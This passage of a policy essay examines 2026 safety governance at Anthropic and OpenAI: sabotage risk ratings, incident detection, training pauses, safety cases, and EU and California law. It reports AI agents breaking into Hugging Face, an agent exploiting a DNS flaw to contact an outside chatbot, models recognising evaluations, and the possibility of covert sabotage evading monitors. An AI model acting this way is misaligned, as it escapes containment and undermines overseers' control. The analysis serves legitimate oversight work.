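A new model also needs at least a partial repeat of the audit before wide use, unless it differs only by a very small amount of extra training. This is a sensible precaution. Models of similar size and training will probably have similar abilities, but Anthropic warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of the final training, so a developer can carry over findings about abilities more safely than findings about goals.

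Opus 4.1 met the conditions, and METR agreed, relying partly on information that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet them, and Anthropic had already seen warning signs that both models could recognise evaluations. By the time the report came out, it no longer covered the company's newest models.

One of the conditions can also miss a large increase in training that is spread over several models. It is triggered when a new model has at least five times as much of a certain kind of training as the *previous* covered model. If two models in a row each have four times as much as the one before, neither triggers the condition, even though the second has 16 times as much as the original. The limit on reasoning would probably catch this, because it always compares the new model with Opus 4. Measuring every condition from the model that the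 developer studied would be safer.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic wrote its next sabotage report in February 2026 because it was losing confidence in its threshold decisions. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The sabotage report gave some protection in case that judgement was wrong.

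Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) agreed, but considered several sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is reasonable for a reviewer to use, but it isn't available to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

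Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its capability thresholds, and introduced regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models. The rating then changed as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Main model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
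| June | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

In April, Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low. The June entry is a correction by Anthropic (2026), which changed the risk in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Such an error is easy to make and hard for a reader to catch when neither label corresponds to a number.

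The August report has a more formal structure, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through claim by claim. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it divides misalignment into three types: known faults, unknown faults that appear in many situations, and unknown faults that appear only in particular ones. The total risk is the sum over the three types:

risk = Σ (chance that the fault exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm left unprevented)

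Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. In an invented example, if the claim is true, an unknown widespread fault has a 1% chance of existing, and safeguards would fail to prevent 50% of the harm. If the claim is false, those figures rise to 10% and 90%, which makes the risk 18 times as high. A 5% chance that the claim is false would then make the average risk 85% higher than if the claim were certain to be true.

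The conclusion therefore now rests on fewer grounds. In 2025 Anthropic could also point out that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. By summer 2026, its models were working for up to 34 hours in cyber tests. The argument now relies more on the models' inability to hide what they do, which is close to the claim METR found least convincing in the pilot.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating on 14 August, citing that summer's incidents in cyber tests. The system card for Mythos 5.1 later repeated the new rating. The company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the analysis of the incidents as still under way on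 31 August, and the company revised its diagnosis in September.

Mowshowitz is inclined to rate the risk "medium", and doubts that the listed pathways represent all the others. Anthropic chose them and then explained why each was unlikely, so they are a poor sample of what might surprise it. The list also had only eight entries by August and no longer included leaks, the pathway Anthropic had considered least well mitigated in 2025.

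No outside reviewer had checked the August argument when it appeared. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had been able to request an external review of a Risk Report since April but had not done so. METR (2026) had reviewed part of the February Risk Report, but that part covered automated research, not sabotage.

### What the absence of incidents can prove

All these reports rely partly on the fact that nobody has seen a model attempt serious sabotage. In the pilot, Anthropic reasoned that if its training produced models that behaved well only in tests, their behaviour should have changed after release. It had seen no such major change in Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Opus 4, although outside researchers and its own staff had spent several person-years looking for misaligned goals.

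How much this proves depends on the chance, d, that someone notices an incident. If incidents occur independently and nobody has noticed any, the rule of three becomes:

upper bound on the expected number of incidents ≈ 3 ÷ d

The bound is 3 if people notice every incident, 30 if they notice one in ten, and 300 if they notice one in a hundred.

The summer's events suggest that d can be low. Anthropic learned of its own cyber-test incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Mowshowitz asks whether a company that missed them would notice sabotage. The comparison is inexact because the runs took place in a partner's test environment, while Anthropic automatically checks much of its own internal use. But the models in those runs wrote openly about what they were doing, and a model committing sabotage might not.

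When METR reviewed Opus 4.6 in March, it was partly reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have known then about a January incident with an early version of the model, which Anthropic found only in August. METR was referring to use after release, so its statement may still be correct, but the model's overall record was worse than it looked.

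Even perfect detection would not reveal a model that is waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic recognised this exception in 2025 but dismissed it because waiting would have required implausibly strong awareness and complex reasoning from the models of the time. That argument becomes less convincing as models become more capable.

In October 2025, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers. It also suggested testing the company's monitors on deliberately misaligned models or on incidents that people had already identified. The share of cases the monitors caught would estimate d, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour tested.

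## Who decides, at OpenAI and under EU and California law

After a risk is rated "low" or "very low", someone still has to decide whether the developer should train the model further, release it or stop. OpenAI made several of these decisions in public in 2026. It paused its most advanced training twice and began to write down who may approve a training run and on what evidence.

### Two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each piece of work separately and let it resume when it met new controls.

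On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards.

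OpenAI gave two main reasons for the hold in its announcement, the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave another reason, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI did not specify in the announcement what result would allow the largest run to start, so outsiders cannot check whether it ends the hold because of evidence or impatience.

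The second pause began on 20 September. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI paused because an agent in training, during a search task, found a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

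### A safety case before each run

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run should go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

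1. The training team writes a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
2. A colleague who did not write it produces a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
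4. During the run, an urgent alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses the training automatically. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, staff start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

The individual veto is a significant change because it lets one worried reviewer stop a run. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the High and Critical thresholds, a worried adviser can be overruled: an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

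Three vetoes add more protection when the reviewers think differently from one another. Suppose a case has a serious flaw that each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing. If they notice it independently, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If they all rely on the same summary and miss the same things, it stays at 50%. The dissent report can help because it gives the reviewers something to read besides the authors' own account. Each extra veto also adds a chance of blocking a sound run by mistake, but that usually only causes a delay.

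Other guidelines make the safety case easier to check later. OpenAI wants to keep tamper-proof records of what agents did and give auditors enough access to verify the case. The leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. After a serious misalignment incident, the company would publish its findings.

### What is in force

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its rules for training are at different stages:

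| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Strictest isolation for work with Astra and for cyber research | In force by August |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | In force by August |
| Staff pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | In force by August |
| Safety case, dissent report and vetoes before a run | OpenAI was introducing them in late September |
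| Automatic stop when a model in research reaches the internet | In force by November |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation | Aspiration |

These rules are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring needed about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a model's whole path from training to release. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that OpenAI divides this path into three stages, research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next. During research, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. During internal use, employees give the model access to the internet, the company's chat system and its source code for their normal work, so safety depends much more on the model's own behaviour.

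The November account also describes a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But the September incident suggests that giving the order takes longer than carrying it out. The monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the work. If this was a top-priority alert, staff should have paused the run much sooner under the August rule.

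The automatic pause in the September guidelines would not have helped either, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and somebody had acknowledged this one. It also would not have helped with the warning in June, when on-call staff looked at suspicious activity and decided that the evaluation could continue. The automatic stop described in November is a better response because it does not depend on convincing a person. It works only for events that a program can recognise, such as a connection to the internet, so people will still have to judge less obvious warnings.

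### What the EU Code requires

OpenAI can change its own procedure at any time. The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

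The Code's chapter on safety and security contains most of the steps from a scenario to a decision:

| Measure | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Write scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified |
| 3.3 | Model how those scenarios could lead to harm |
| 3.4 | Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is |
| 4.1 | Define when a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
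| 4.2 | Proceed only if the risks meet those criteria |
| 7.2 | Explain in a report why the risks are acceptable, and what would make that explanation fail |
| 7.7 | Give the report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market |

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues suggested that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules. The Code does not require a safety case by name, but a report under Measure 7.2 must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, much as a safety case does. The conditions under which that explanation would fail can serve as triggers, like the one suggested for inability arguments.

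The Code lets developers define acceptable risk, which they normally do under Measure 4.1 through capability tiers that they write themselves. Their risk estimates under Measure 3.4 can be probabilities, scores or descriptions in words.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control. The top cyber tier closely matches the Critical threshold. OpenAI considers its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and relies more on monitoring after release. The company will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", but the framework's section on accepting risk does not give those levels as numbers.

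The AI Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only four months old, so developers still have little idea how weak a justification must be for the AI Office to reject it. The office receives the report, but a developer does not need its approval to release a model.

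### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

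The law sets no maximum risk and does not require a safety case, an outside audit or the state's permission to release a model. A developer with lenient criteria could comply by covering the required topics, describing those criteria honestly and following them.

This is partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published after the law's first year, explains that policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check what the companies report. It is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

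The checking is the weaker part so far. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so any gaps in California's approach may spread.

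### One break, four criteria

The EU and California laws both leave developers free to choose what counts as an acceptable risk, and the choice can reverse a decision. Developers and regulators have four main options: set capability thresholds, set a numerical limit on risk, compare the model with others already available, or weigh the risk against the benefits.

Suppose ten red-teamers spend 500 hours between them attacking a new model's biological safeguards, and one of them gets a full set of dangerous answers once. The developer fixes that vulnerability, but there may be others like it. The rest of the example uses the invented figures from the misuse case, in which 200 people attempt an attack each year. If all of them could get past the safeguards, the model would add 2.0 successful attacks a year. The developer's limit is 0.5.

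Reviewers can't settle this case with a capability threshold, because the break doesn't change what the model can do without safeguards. They still have to judge whether safeguards that failed once in 500 hours are sufficient. Two careful reviewers could disagree, and under a procedure like OpenAI's, the more cautious one would prevail.

A numerical limit forces the developer to do the calculation. If each attacker is as skilled as the red team and spends 50 hours trying, then:

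share who get through = 1 − e^(−50/500) = 9.5%

The model would add 0.095 × 2.0 = 0.19 successes a year, which is within the limit. But a single break is weak evidence of the true rate. Even if the true rate were 4.74 breaks every 500 hours, the red team would have a 5% chance of seeing no more than one in that time. At that rate, 38% of attackers would get through, and the model would add 0.76 successes a year, which is above the limit. The developer therefore needs to decide before the test whether the limit applies to the best estimate or the cautious estimate. To meet the limit on the cautious estimate, the red team would have to work for about another 325 hours without a second break.

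A developer that compares its model with those already available could decide to release it immediately. If a rival's model gives the same help to anyone who spends $300 on jailbreaking it, the added risk could be close to zero, and the decision would depend on the rival's carelessness.

A developer can avoid that problem by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, so a careless release by another company in 2026 does not make OpenAI's model look safer. The *Preparedness Framework* is less strict because it allows OpenAI, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The EU Code uses comparison more narrowly, to reduce some duties for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already had a full assessment.

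Weighing benefits would probably lead to a short delay. The ten red-teamers could do another 325 hours of testing in about a week. Unless the model has an urgent use, a week without it is a small loss compared with the chance of finding another vulnerability. The developer could also release it immediately to vetted medical researchers, which would keep much of the benefit. The answer might be different if the fix would take a year. This criterion is the easiest to manipulate, because the developer may count its own revenue as a public benefit, while the people who would suffer from an attack have no say in the decision.

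| Criterion | Likely decision after one break |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Depends on the reviewers' judgement |
| Limit of 0.5, best estimate | Release |
| Limit of 0.5, cautious estimate | Test for about 325 more hours |
| Comparison with a weakly guarded rival | Release |
| Weighing of benefits | Delay for a week, or release to vetted users |

If a developer releases the model in the EU, its report to the AI Office should explain why the remaining risk is acceptable despite the break. The explanation would no longer hold if, for example, a similar jailbreak were published. In California, the developer would have to follow its published framework and summarise its assessment. A break in a red-team exercise would not, by itself, count as a critical safety incident that the developer must report.

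### The developer as judge

In all these arrangements, the developer chooses the tests, writes the argument and makes the first decision on it, although it earns money only if the argument is accepted. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous".

Events at OpenAI this year offer some support for this worry. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks as it prepared to go public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team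 and said that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks all report to the head of safety. Several senior safety staff also left around this time, though their departures alone don't show that anyone had overruled them.

The pauses are evidence on the other side, because OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Commercial pressure can even favour caution, because a company needs its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thinks more researchers would have left without a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But the first pause came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so it shows that OpenAI can stop after a serious failure and is weaker evidence that it would stop because a written safety argument was doubtful.

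The quickest remedy is internal opposition, such as the dissent report and the vetoes. It takes few resources and can keep up with frequent releases, but the people who use it work for the company. In the misuse case, Clymer and colleagues wanted red-teamers to hold no shares, a condition that a chief scientist is unlikely to meet. Performance reviews could also lead leaders to hide incidents that might count against them. OpenAI reduces this danger somewhat by letting any employee propose an incident for publication and by searching for incidents itself.

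*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as supervisors do at large banks, and companies that hide known risks would face legal consequences. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports a milder version, in which public institutions evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

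The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, which is a reason to have examiners follow a model from the start rather than arrive just before its release. Enough qualified examiners will also be hard to find. One co-author of *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers, Dean Ball, now works at OpenAI. This doesn't make their work on the report biased, but it suggests that regulators and developers recruit from the same small group of experts. Legal consequences could also make internal criticism less candid. Someone writing a dissent report might soften it if a court could use it against the company, so a liability law would need to protect honest internal criticism.

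Neither remedy removes the pressure from competitors. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that all leading developers agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed where the limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. If the developers settle those points among themselves, the agreement could reduce what each of them loses by waiting, but they would still be judging their own safety cases.
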